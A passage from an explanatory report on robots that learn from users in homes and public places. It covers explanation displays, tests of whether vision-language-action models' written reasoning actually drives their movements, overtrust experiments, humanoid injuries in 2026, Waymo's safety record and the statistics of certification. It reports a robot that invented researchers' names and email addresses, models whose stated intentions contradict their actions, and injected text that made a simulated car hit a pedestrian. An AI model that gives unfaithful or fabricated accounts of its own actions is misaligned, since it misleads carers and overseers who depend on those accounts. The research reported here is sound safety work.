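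In the drink example, a red marker could show the carer which part of the table her demonstrations never covered. A green marker is harder to interpret because it shows that the copies agree, and copies that learned from the same three demonstrations can all choose the same route over the keyboard.

### Sight, sound and touch

The review by Habibian and colleagues also compares ways to present this information. Pictures are best for anything with a position, such as a planned route. Screens are cheap and familiar, but they flatten depth and draw people's eyes away from the robot. In a 2020 comparison by Diehl and colleagues, which the review cites, people made as many mistakes in judging robot movements through a headset as on a screen, although they preferred the headset. *Explainable Human-Robot Training and Cooperation with Augmented Reality* (2023) demonstrates a robot that displays its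 intentions through a headset while it helps people with limited mobility. Only the wearer can see what a headset shows, so at the carer's table both the carer and the person in the chair would need one. Lights on the arm carry much less information, but everyone in the room can see them.

Sound reaches people who are looking elsewhere, so it suits alerts, such as a tone when the arm starts to move with a hot drink. Long spoken messages work less well. The review cites a 2019 study by Struckmeier and colleagues in which short, focused messages helped people find errors in a robot's policy more accurately than longer ones did.

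A person can also notice touch signals without looking, and touch is the best of the three at conveying force. Habibian and colleagues describe a system in which inflatable pads around the robot's arm swell at the joint whose movement is uncertain, so a person guiding the arm feels where it needs help. This would suit the carer while she is teaching, but it cannot warn the seated person, who isn't touching the arm.

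Combining channels often helps if each serves a different purpose. In a 2021 experiment by Mullen and colleagues, a headset showed what the arm had learned and a wristband buzzed when it needed help. The two together worked better than either alone. Extra channels can also confuse people, so the carer's arm should probably show its route in one way and use a single alert for everything urgent.

### Why did it do that?

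Most research on this question concerns failures that the robot itself detects, such as dropping an object or finding no room to put it down. *User Study Exploring the Role of Explanation of Failures by Robots* (2023) describes four levels of explanation. If the arm found a laptop where it meant to put the tea, they might look like this:

| Level | What the carer would see or hear |
|---|---|
| Gesture only | The arm stops above the table and the robot shakes its head |
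| Failed action | "I can't put the cup down. Please take it." |
| Cause | "I can't put the cup down because the laptop is in the way. Please take it." |
| Cause and history | "I picked the cup up, but I can't put it down because the laptop is in the way." |

Knowing the cause of a failure helps people fix it. In the pick-and-place study in *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), people chose the right way to recover significantly more often when the explanation gave the context of the failure than when it named only the failed action or when they had none. A carer who hears only that the arm can't put the cup down might take the cup, start the task again or call for help. If she hears that a laptop is in the way, she can move it and let the arm finish.

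In pilot tests for *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023), people needed some basic movement from the robot to understand a failure, especially when the spoken explanation was brief. In one gesture, the robot lowered its arm while holding an object to show that it could not carry the object. A robot holding hot tea should signal the problem with a light or a sound instead.

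The simplest way to produce an explanation is to fill in a template sentence from the robot's log. If the log records a completed "pick up", a failed "put down" and an obstacle called "laptop", a program can write any of the spoken messages in the table. But someone has to write a template for each kind of failure. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021) replaced the templates with an encoder-decoder, a pair of neural networks, one that compresses the input into numbers and one that turns those numbers into a sentence. Its explanations helped non-experts find a failure's cause and solution just as well as hand-written ones did, and the method also worked in an environment it had not been trained on.

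A language model could write a more flexible account from the same log. Safety Chip used one to explain blocked actions, though to the planning software rather than a person. But language models can get the facts wrong, as GPT-4o did when it described objects that were not in people's demonstrations. A home robot should therefore show the log entries behind each explanation, so that the carer can at least check whether the laptop was in the way.

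These methods all need a failure to explain. If the arm carries the tea straight over the keyboard and delivers it, the log records a success, so the software has nothing to explain. The carer has to ask for an explanation, and a 2017 method by Hayes and Shah, which Habibian and colleagues describe, lets her do so. When a person asks a question such as "When do you inspect a part?", the software finds all the situations in which the policy would take that action, looks for a description that fits them and puts it into a sentence such as "I inspect a part when that part is the wrong size or shape."

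The carer could ask in which situations the arm changes its route. If the answer mentions people but not laptops, she has found the missing rule before anything spills. In later work by Brawer and colleagues, a person can reply with a correction, such as telling the robot not to inspect parts by size, and the robot temporarily changes its behaviour. However, the software can describe situations only in terms that somebody has defined. If nobody has defined "above the laptop", the answer may describe the same behaviour using distance from the table's edge, and the carer will not learn that the laptop does not affect it.

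### What can it not do?

People usually discover a robot's limits by watching it fail, which can be dangerous when the robot is holding something like boiling water. Some robots can show a limit by moving. Habibian and colleagues describe one that repeatedly starts to lift an object to show that the object is too heavy. Augmented reality can show limits before the robot moves.

*Explainable OOHRI* (Wang, Kari and Abtahi, 2026) presents X-OOHRI, a headset system that places a virtual copy over each real object. The user drags the copy to where the object should go. Before the real robot moves, software checks whether it can reach the object, whether the object fits the gripper and whether it is light enough to lift. If any check fails, the copy turns red and a label gives the reason, such as "Too high to reach". The user can then ask for an automatic solution, choose an alternative, help by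 hand or ignore the warning. A menu also lists the robot's actions for the object and greys out any that are currently impossible.

For these checks, a vision-language model, GPT-5.1, estimates each object's size, weight and possible uses from pictures, and takes the limits of the robot from its technical data sheet. For 20 objects, it put 98.7% of the properties in the right category. If the real robot fails anyway, the software logs the error and attaches the message to the object so the user can read it later.

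Fourteen people aged 18 to 25 tried the system without a physical robot. They completed all the tasks, including clearing books from an area they wanted a robot to vacuum and opening a door for it. All 14 agreed that the system helped them understand what the robots could and could not do. But when asked to name the limits they had just experienced, only nine recalled that the vacuum could not clean under objects, seven that it could not open a closed door and five that the robots' reach was limited. Four participants needed extra technical help. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the headset worked better than a spoken list of limits would have.

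The display is also less precise than it looks. In separate trials with a real robot, 16 of 20 pick-and-place instructions succeeded, so an object that had passed every check could still fall or end up in the wrong place. The virtual objects were about 7.5 cm out of line with the real ones, roughly the width of a mug, until the user spent about 13 seconds recalibrating. The researchers also modelled the room by hand and checked the model's estimates themselves, which nobody would do in a home.

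In the tea example, such a display could turn the virtual cup red when the carer drags it over the laptop, if someone has given the software that rule. The arm's reach and weight limits come from a data sheet, but what it has learned from her does not. An arm that can lift the cup and reach the chair would pass every check even if she had never taught it to keep the cup level.

Wang and colleagues found that the vision-language model makes errors about properties that are not visible, such as the weight of an opaque bottle. A mug of tea poses the same problem, and a display based on the assumption that the mug is empty would show no limit on speed or tilt. Letting a user ignore a warning is reasonable when the worst outcome is a failed attempt to reach a high shelf, but a home robot should not allow it for a hot drink.

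## Do explanations make people safer or only more trusting?

An explanation prevents harm only if it is true of the policy that moves the robot, and the person understands it, judges correctly from it when to rely on the robot, and acts in time. Suppose the arm carries tea over the laptop and reports that a vase was blocking the other side, so the carer moves the vase and leaves the room. If the arm had never learned to avoid laptops, it will carry the next cup over the keyboard too, with nobody watching, and the carer would have been safer with no explanation.

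Moderately good performance at each step gives little protection overall. If each of the four steps worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work 41% of the time.

### Is the explanation true?

A language model can describe a robot's action without access to what caused it. Many talking robots use a separate model that receives a question, perhaps with a log of events, and writes a likely answer. *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* (2025) describes one such robot in a vehicle. When people testing it asked why it was there, it made up details about the experiment and gave names and email addresses for researchers who did not exist. An untrained person would have found these answers plausible.

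Some vision-language-action models write out their reasoning before they move, which seems to solve the problem because the text comes first. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write the process as

π(a, z | o) = π(a | z, o) × π(z | o)

where o is what the robot observes, z is the text and a is the action. The text depends on the observation, but the action depends on both the text and the observation. The network can therefore learn to produce a sensible reason and a sensible movement separately from the same camera image. They will usually agree, even if neither caused the other. Foutter and colleagues call reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that actually produced the action, and point out that reasoning can improve a robot's performance without being faithful.

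Some designs deliberately separate the robot's reasoning text from its movement. In *TacitVLA* (2026), the part that produces movement never reads the current reasoning text, so the robot doesn't have to wait for it. On tasks that need memory, the model writes its notes while the robot is already moving.

Researchers can test faithfulness by changing only the text and checking whether the movement changes. A simpler check is to compare the stated intention with what the robot does next. Karnik, Lee and colleagues did this in *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) for DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm. When its text stated an intention to grasp or release something, the gripper moved as stated 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time and hardly moved in the other 76.1%. Timing explains some of the cases where it hardly moved, since the model may plan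 to grasp a cup well before the gripper needs to close, but the opposite movements are harder to explain.

The researchers also replaced the arm's written reasoning in 100 simulated runs. The arm succeeded in 86% of runs with its own reasoning, 89% with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with none. The differences were too small to be reliable, so the test showed no benefit from correct reasoning.

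Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) reached a different result with the same model in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*. They changed the object named in the instruction, in the reasoning, or in both, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". Each row below covers 600 simulated runs.

| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
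| Correct | Names the wrong object | 76.5% |
| Names the wrong object | The model's own, based on that instruction | 11.5% |
| Names the wrong object | Correct | 59.3% |

Correct reasoning recovered more than half of the performance lost to the bad instruction, so the text can influence how the arm moves. The two results are consistent if the text matters mainly when nothing else indicates the goal. Trinh and colleagues ran their main test on ten tasks that share one scene, where the camera image alone cannot show which task the person wants. In an earlier run, wrong reasoning lowered performance by 19.3 percentage points on those tasks but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on three other sets, where the scene or the type of task revealed more about the goal.

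For the carer, this suggests that the arm's text might affect who gets the tea, but a sentence about keeping clear of the laptop might not change the route. Neither study tested a safety rule.

Deleting a model's reasoning text altogether is a weak test of whether the text's meaning affects what the model does. In *CoTinyVLA* (2026), removing the reasoning from a small model cut its success from 100% to 0% over 40 simulated runs. But a model that has always had text in that position may fail simply because an input it expects is missing. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. In two of them, AutoVLA and ORION, removing the text or replacing it with filler changed the planned path about five times as much as changing its meaning did.

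### When the words match the movement

Researchers have run more of these tests on driving models than on robot arms, and the results show why agreement between a model's words and its movement is weak evidence that the words guided the movement. AutoVLA went in the direction it had stated, left or right, in 187 of 202 scenes, although the meaning of its text had little influence on its path. The model probably based both the text and the path on the same view of the road.

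In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that the driving model ORION's stated intentions matched its driving better than those of the two other models they compared. They took a piece of ORION's reasoning that made the car brake and inserted it at every step of another drive, which shortened the predicted path by an average of 0.44 m. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 m, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.85 m. The meaning of ORION's reasons was therefore not what slowed the car, although a passenger reading them would have found them convincing.

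Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from Nvidia, does respond to the meaning of text when setting its speed. Text about a pedestrian or a stopped car made it brake on an empty road. Karnik and colleagues used software to detect faulty reasoning as the model wrote it and redirect the model, and the collision rate on 300 difficult drives fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. But Manalu and colleagues found that the model steered in its stated direction in only 71 of 155 scenes, slightly worse than chance. That figure may be a little low, because they judged direction by where the path ended, and a car that moves slightly left can still end up on the right if the road bends. Even so, a model's text can be a good guide to its braking but not to its steering.

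Developers can also make a robot follow the plan it writes. In *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote a plan and then proposed several movements. Software simulated the outcome of each, and a vision-language model chose the one that best matched the plan. This improved success by 8% on familiar tasks and by up to 15% over earlier methods on new combinations of skills. The method worked in simulation, where the software could try out every movement in a copy of the scene, but a robot in a real kitchen has no such copy.

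A carer cannot run these tests, so the manufacturer has to run them on each model and again after each update. Reports from a safety filter are easier to trust. If the filter blocks a route over the laptop and a program writes "route over the laptop blocked" from the filter's log, the report gives the actual cause of the change in movement.

### Understanding an explanation without acting on it

People can take in an explanation and still make the same decision. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people a video of a home health robot that told its user to take a medicine at 4 pm, when the user remembered 5 pm. For half the participants, the robot only repeated the time. For the rest, it gave a detailed explanation with system records, which showed a change made through the family's shared account.

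The explanation changed what people thought had happened. Without it, 50% blamed the user's memory and 5% thought somebody else had changed the robot's information. With it, 22% blamed the user's memory and 35% thought somebody else had changed the information. If a child may have edited the schedule, the sensible response is to check the label on the medicine or call the pharmacy. But among the 166 people who chose one of the two times, 63% of those who had the explanation followed the robot, compared with 73% of those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

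Wang and colleagues describe the overall result, 68% following the robot, as a tendency towards overtrust, which means relying on a robot more than its reliability justifies. The worry is reasonable, but the study does not establish overtrust because nobody knew which time was right. Participants were also deciding for a fictional person, at no risk to themselves.

### Do people rely on the robot at the right times?

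Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the robot is. Questionnaires measure how much people say they trust a robot, but safety depends on what they do. *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes a well-known experiment that measured what people did. Each participant first followed a guide robot through a building on an ordinary errand, and the robot guided half of them badly. Minutes later, the researchers set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot, including those it had just guided badly.

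In follow-up tests, the only way the researchers found to stop people following the robot was to have it make mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some people followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* The participants were mostly young university students, and they may have guessed that the fire was not real or felt they had to follow the robot to finish the experiment. The study shows that seeing a robot fail may not make people cautious moments later, but it does not show that everyone would follow a robot into a fire.

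The clearest comparison of correct and incorrect explanations comes from chatbots. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of prepared AI answers, some of them wrong. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. For a robot, the equivalent of a source would be something the carer can check herself, such as the camera image the arm used to decide the mug was empty.

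People seem to treat a fluent explanation as a sign of competence and pay less attention to its content. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues this from studies in psychology and medicine, and proposes making people answer a question such as "Why might this AI recommendation be wrong?" before they accept advice. A carer might be willing to do that once, when the arm has learned a new route, but not every time it brings a cup of tea.

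In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who learned the right answer after each question came to rely less on a bad assistant. Those who never learned it were as easily persuaded by an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row as by one that had been right. Similarly, the carer learns that the arm was wrong if it spills a cup, but if it carries one safely over the keyboard while she is looking elsewhere, she doesn't find out about the mistake and may keep trusting the arm.

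The problem could be worse with robots than these results suggest. In *Let people fail!* (2024), a humanoid robot and a computer gave people personalized explanations during a task, and the robot persuaded them to drop their first choice more often than the computer did.

### Trust after the robot has learned something new

People's trust in a robot mostly depends on what they see it do. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a success on construction-style tasks raised trust quickly and a failure cut it sharply. Learning can change a robot's policy without any visible event, so people trust the new version as they did the old one.

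*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied this question with 280 people and a simulated agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves, and the software then switched to whichever of several ready-made policies best matched the corrections. Participants knew that an update could make the agent worse, and most could accept or reject it after seeing the old and new versions side by side.

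Updates often made the agent worse. In a group that received every update automatically, only 65% improved the agent's average performance. When participants saw both versions of the agent on the board they had just corrected, they made the right choice about harmful updates 42.0% of the time, which is worse than guessing. This rose to 72.7% when they saw both versions on the board where the two scores differed most.

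People liked both kinds of demonstration about equally, but thought the one on the familiar board better showed how their corrections had changed the agent. A manufacturer that chose between the two by customer satisfaction could easily choose the one that hides harmful updates.

Solomon and colleagues also measured reliance by letting participants choose, at the end, whether to play a round themselves or let the agent play, with a bonus that depended on the score. Those who had seen the contrasting boards were the most willing to let the agent play, though their lead over two of the three other groups was not statistically reliable. Only in that group did the people who let the agent play have better agents than those who played themselves, as we would expect if their trust were calibrated.

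After an update, the carer's robot arm could show its old and new routes on a table arranged to make them differ as much as possible, perhaps with the laptop right beside the chair. The software in the experiment found the most revealing board by using the correct scoring rule, which a home robot doesn't have. The robot can find the table layout on which its routes differ most, but the carer has to judge which route is better.

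### Older people, children and people with dementia

*Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) compared younger and older adults' trust in robots that give physical help and sometimes make errors. Older adults' trust held up better after errors, contrary to the researchers' expectations, partly because they judged the robot on things other than its performance. This may make a robot easier to introduce into a care home, but an older resident may also keep relying on a robot arm that has started to go wrong.

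None of the reliance experiments above was designed to test children or people with cognitive impairment. It is hard for someone with dementia to follow an explanation, remember it and connect it to the robot arm's current movement. The scenario in the medication video is also more worrying for people with dementia, because a person who knows her memory is poor has good reason to believe the robot and little chance of noticing when it is wrong. If the seated person in the tea example has dementia, the carer can use an explanation on her behalf, but only while in the room.

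### Acting in time

A 15-word spoken warning takes about six seconds, and the arm could cross the table in that time. Software that checks a robot's reasoning is not much faster. In tests by Karnik and colleagues, producing and correcting a robot arm's reasoning took 4.4 seconds per decision on a data-centre chip.

So an explanation can help someone before the arm starts moving or after it has finished, but hardly at all while it is moving. None of the experiments described here measured whether an explanation led a person to stop a physical robot before it hurt somebody.

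### Explanation or predictability?

Karnik and colleagues treat a robot's readable reasoning as a possible safety interface, where software or a person could catch a mistaken belief before the robot acts on it. Other researchers would protect an untrained person with a robot that moves the same way every time and a stop control that always works. The stop control doesn't depend on the robot's explanation being true, and the person can use it without understanding the policy.

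Those who favour explanation reply that a stop control helps only a person who knows when to use it. An arm carrying tea smoothly over a laptop appears to be working well, so a carer who doesn't know that it has no rule about laptops has no reason to press the button. Stopping also has drawbacks. Narayan notes that assembly robots often stop whenever a person enters their workspace, and that they need to stop less often when people can anticipate what they will do. A robot that learns on the job will not stay predictable, because the carer's expectations are based on its earlier behaviour.

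Supporters of predictability can answer that the carer needs to see what has changed but doesn't need a reason for it. The comparison that worked best for Solomon and colleagues showed behaviour without giving reasons. The arm could also keep its old route for hot drinks until she has watched it take the new one with an empty cup.

Readable reasoning can also create a danger of its own if it controls the robot. Nguyen and colleagues inserted text telling Alpamayo 1.5 that the road was clear while a pedestrian stood near the kerb. The simulated car, which had always stopped before, hit the pedestrian in all four trials. The same text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. The simulator was unlike the model's training data, which probably exaggerated the influence of the text. Still, Nguyen and colleagues describe a trade-off in which text that controls movement more strongly explains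 it better but also passes on more of its errors.

Predictable behaviour does not guarantee calibrated trust either. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) varied how explainable, legible and predictable a robot was, and each raised people's questionnaire ratings of trust in its performance. A carer who has seen a robot make 300 identical deliveries may stop watching and be out of reach of the stop control when the seated person leans forward.

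While a hot cup is moving, the case for predictability is stronger than the case for explanations, because predictability requires less of the people at the table. The stop control should be within reach of both the seated person and the carer, and should stop the arm without spilling the tea. Explanations are more useful when the carer is deciding whether to let the arm carry a full cup. But a false explanation can persuade her as easily as a true one, so a manufacturer should not count explanations as a substitute for a speed limit, a filter or a stop control.

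## What has happened where these robots already work among the public?

Very few of the robots now working among the public learn from the people around them. Most humanoids perform in shows, collect training data or are used in research laboratories. A company employee remotely controls the best-known home robot during its harder chores. The injuries that news organisations reported in 2026 happened at the shows.

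### How many robots, and where

Factories had about five million industrial robots in 2025, according to Market Business News. Humanoids number only in the tens of thousands, and market researchers disagree about the total. About 2,500 shipped in 2024. For 2025, Chan's *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (2026) cites a count of more than 13,000, while IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) gives more than 18,000. For the first half of 2026, TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100, and Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives more than 22,000. The two counts differ even for a single maker, AgiBot, at 8,400 and 9,700. Forecasts for all of 2026 range from just over 50,000 to the 82,000 that Rachman and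 colleagues cite.

Counterpoint estimates that more than 60% of the half-year's shipments went to entertainment, data production and research, 19% to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. It doesn't list homes separately, and all other uses make up at most about 3% of shipments, or some 660 robots. TechNode's figure for industrial and commercial uses is more than 70%, probably because it counts paid performances as commercial.

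Some shops already use humanoid robots. The Chinese maker Galbot works with the delivery company Meituan on pharmacies, and Counterpoint describes unstaffed pharmacies as vital places to gather training data. Later versions may therefore learn from customers who never meant to teach them. Small delivery robots have worked on American university campuses since about 2019, and a remote operator can take over when one gets stuck.

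The evidence from care settings mostly concerns other kinds of robot. A 2025 review of 41 studies, which Market Business News summarises, covered robots for emotional support, communication, physical assistance and health management. The review found benefits for depression and quality of life, but also concerns about usability and safety. It does not show that a humanoid can safely give personal care.

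The home robot closest to the carer's is 1X's NEO. In *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promised that it would open doors, fetch things and turn off lights from its first day and learn other skills with use. Customers reserved 10,000 within five days, according to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), though a reservation requires only a refundable $200 deposit. The first robots 1X produced went mainly to its staff, who test them at home, and the company promised deliveries in 2026 to only some customers. Its announcement gives the number of reservations and the factory's capacity, but not how many robots are working in customers' homes.

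Other companies bring a robot to the home for a few hours. A cleaning service in Beijing sends a human cleaner with a robot that can sort shoes, fold clothes and change bin bags. The customer Chan interviewed found it amazing to watch but too big for a small house. In San Francisco, Tau Robotics charges $60 an hour to clean with a humanoid, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. Tesla is keeping the Optimus humanoids it built in 2026 inside the company for testing and data collection, according to La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica*.

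### Who is steering the home robot?

Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) describes a day that Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal spent with NEO. The robot put forks in a dishwasher, wiped a table, folded her sweater and fetched water from the fridge, all under the remote control of a 1X employee. SMARTmania describes an early press test, apparently the same one, in which fetching the water took more than a minute and the robot nearly fell while closing the dishwasher. SMARTmania does not give the cause of the near-fall, which could have been the operator's steering or the robot's balance control.

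1X has been open about its use of remote operators. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said that operators would do a significant part of the work at first, and that the earliest buyers must accept an employee seeing them and their homes through the robot's cameras. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggests that 1X's robot, NEO, probably can't do tasks longer than about 30 seconds alone. It also reports that the Chinese maker Unitree tells customers to expect remote operation for most tasks.

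The owner has some control over these sessions. The operator can connect only after the owner approves it by voice or phone, and rings of light on the robot's head change colour while a person is steering. 1X promises to blur people in the operator's view and to let owners mark rooms that the robot may not enter. Marking a room sets a written safety rule, which an untrained person can do and software can enforce. But the rule applies to whole rooms, so it would not keep a cup away from a laptop.

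An operator in the United States may be far better than the carer at steering a robot arm, but he doesn't know that the person in the chair leans forward without warning. Blurring the video might also make the start of that movement harder to see. If he carries the tea too close to that person, the robot can also learn to do the same from the recording. The carer would have to brief him before the session.

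Remote help also lets strangers see inside the house. SMARTmania reports that development versions of a Roomba vacuum cleaner photographed testers' homes in 2020, and that contract workers who labelled the pictures shared some in closed social media groups, including one of a woman on the toilet. The testers had agreed to the data collection.

In January, 1X (2026) announced a model that, according to the company, lets NEO attempt requested tasks it has never seen. The model generates a short video of the task and turns it into movement. SMARTmania reports that the model needs about 12 seconds of computing for five seconds of motion and that NEO still has trouble pouring. One of 1X's videos shows NEO taking a mug from a person and carrying it to the kitchen, the reverse of the carer's task.

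As NEO learns, it should need a remote operator less often. If 1X published each month the share of working hours NEO spent under remote control, buyers could see whether that share was falling.

### Injuries and failures in 2026

Around 1 June, a humanoid performing martial arts at a tourist site in Xinjiang, in north-west China, kicked a boy in the abdomen but did not seriously hurt him. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports about harm involving AI, records that the robot was moving near children without clear barriers. It identifies the robot as probably a Unitree G1 and does not establish the cause. The boy's mother complained that staff reacted slowly, according to a Shanghai Daily report quoted in NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026). TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026) reports that his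 parents went to the police.

The accounts differ on who or what controlled the kick. Futurism's *Robot in Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Small Child* implies that someone was operating the robot remotely. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) describes such shows as sequences of programmed moves and reports that the boy leaned in during a spinning kick. Both could be true if an operator started a fixed routine.

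Other failures had different triggers. The World Robot Conference case below comes from a newspaper column (Mint, 2026) and the Shanxi case from a brief mention by Lim, so both need more caution than the kick.

| Event | Harm | Apparent trigger | Remote control | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dance at a festival in Shanxi, March | Injury to a child, no details | Swinging arm; no reason given | Not mentioned | Lim |
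| Show in front of a crowd, earlier in 2026 | A man's bleeding nose | The robot lost its balance, fell and thrashed | Not mentioned | Futurism |
| School sports day in Xinjiang, May | No injury mentioned | The robot tripped, fell and kept kicking | Not mentioned | NDTV |
| World Robot Conference, Beijing | No injury mentioned | The robot lost its remote connection and collapsed | Yes | Mint |

None of these accounts blames a broken part or anything the robot had learned from users. NDTV says that the robot at the school became confused because there were too many people, but gives no evidence. Hindustan Times gives a more general explanation, which Nvidia's Jim Fan calls the "blind gymnast" problem. A robot that has practised a routine in simulation repeats it much as a blindfolded gymnast would, and cannot adapt when a kerb or a small child gets in the way. A barrier would have protected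 the boy whatever the robot's software.

Three of the robots kept moving after they fell. In Beijing, staff had to pin the machine down to switch it off. Cutting power to a standing humanoid is risky, but it could be much less dangerous once the robot is on the floor. Mint's columnist calls for a hardware switch that works without the internet or the robot's cooperation.

A light robot can still be dangerous. The G1 weighs about 70 pounds (32 kg), and NEO, which 1X presents as gentle, weighs 66 pounds (30 kg). NEO has a soft body, and its tendon-driven joints should yield more easily. But 1X also advertises that it can lift over 150 pounds, more than it needs to carry a cup or fold a towel.

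### The Waymo comparison

Waymo's driverless taxis are the best-measured learned system operating among untrained people. They give more than half a million rides a week. Waymo's engineers, not the passengers, train the software, partly in simulations of outlandish situations, as Hindustan Times notes, and they decide when to release an update.

Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Luck is unlikely to explain a gap that large over so many miles. The choice of comparison drivers, which Waymo made itself, matters more because crash rates differ between quiet suburbs, city centres and freeways. Outsiders can check part of the crash count, because many crashes also leave police reports and insurance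 claims.

On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept its cars running on city streets. By 30 November it had also issued two safety recalls, one still without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

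A driver who sees patrol cars holding back traffic knows to wait behind them. The failure to wait happened despite a low average crash rate, and a home has many more unwritten rules like this one.

The 82% is good evidence that a learned system can be safer than people when experts control each release and measure the results over a very long distance. The carer's arm would have neither advantage. It would also have no human record to compare with, since accidents such as spilling tea on someone don't appear in police reports. Faults would be harder to fix too. Waymo can change one set of software and pause all its cars, but if thousands of households have each taught their own arm, a manufacturer's fix has to work on thousands of different policies.

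### What the incident reports leave out

Calculating an injury rate requires the hours of use as well as the number of injuries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20,000 humanoids injure ten people in a year. If each robot spent 10 hours near people, the rate is one injury per 20,000 hours. If each spent 1,000 hours, it is one per two million. Shipment figures don't show which rate is closer to the truth, because a robot may dance at events every weekend or sit unused in a laboratory.

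BMW counted the hours a Figure humanoid worked at its South Carolina plant in 2025. The robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, with extra safety barriers and partitions around it, Market Business News reports. Even if nobody was injured in that time, the true rate could still be as high as about one injury every 420 hours, at 95% confidence. By comparison, Waymo's cars have driven 270 million miles, or about 18 million hours if they average 15 miles an hour.

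News reports also favour events that somebody filmed. The kick in Xinjiang happened in front of a crowd with phones. A scald in a home kitchen would probably not be filmed, and in many places no law requires the owner or the manufacturer to report it. The known cases therefore overrepresent incidents at shows, and the lack of reported home injuries is weak evidence that home robots are safe, especially while so few are in use.

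When a robot learns on the job, the policy that caused an accident may have been replaced by the time anyone investigates. AgiBot's experimental robots typically received each new version of their policy within a minute. If the carer's arm scalds someone on Tuesday and learns from two more deliveries on Wednesday, testing it on Thursday will not show what it would have done on Tuesday. An investigator would need a saved copy of the policy, the lessons it was trained on, the sensor recordings and the safety filter's log.

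The investigator would also need to know whether the robot or a remote operator was in control at each moment. Otherwise, the company might retrain the robot's policy after a spill that the operator caused. A home robot could save all of this automatically whenever someone presses stop, which would also record near misses.

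## Can a robot that keeps changing be certified as safe?

A safety certificate describes one design at one moment. An assessor studies the drawings, the software and the manufacturer's risk assessment, usually tests a sample machine, and issues a certificate for the model. The certificate covers every later machine that matches the sample, and the manufacturer has to return to the assessor if it changes anything that could affect safety. This suits a factory arm that repeats one program for ten years, but a robot arm that learns from a carer stops matching the sample after the first lesson.

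In the European Union, the manufacturer usually checks its own machine against the law and attaches the CE mark itself. Only some categories of machine need to be checked by an independent test organisation, which EU law calls a notified body.

Even an outside certificate may cover less than a buyer assumes. AiMOGA, the robotics unit of the Chinese carmaker Chery, says its Mornine is the first humanoid certified in both hardware and software under EU rules, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). The test organisation TÜV Rheinland assessed its mechanical, electrical and functional safety, radio, and data protection. These assessments cover Mornine as its engineers designed it, but not what an individual robot might learn from its owner.

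### What clean tests can show

Suppose the arm fails in a share p of its deliveries. The chance of n clean deliveries in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, a clean run of that length would be surprising, so testers can rule out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is close to 3/n when n is large. This is why 300 clean trials still allow a failure rate of 1%. A robot that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 movements, like the one in Rachman and colleagues' example, could therefore pass a test of 300 movements.

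One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n. After one spill in 300 deliveries, the limit on the spill rate is about 1.6%, and bringing it back to 1% takes about 474 deliveries in total with no second spill. Engineers who fix the cause of the spill can start a new count, but they can't include clean runs from before the fix, because those came from a different version of the robot.

Ruling out rare, serious harm takes far more testing. Showing that an arm scalds someone less than once in a million movements takes three million movements without a scald, or 300 days at 10,000 a day. A hundred robots could do it in three days if they all ran the same policy. But if a hundred households have each taught their own arm, there are a hundred policies, and three days of testing can only show that each one scalds someone less than about once in 10,000 movements.

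The formula also assumes that the trials are representative of the conditions in which the arm will be used. For example, three hundred deliveries to a dummy that never leans forward provide no evidence that the arm is safe with a person who does.

### What is left after an update

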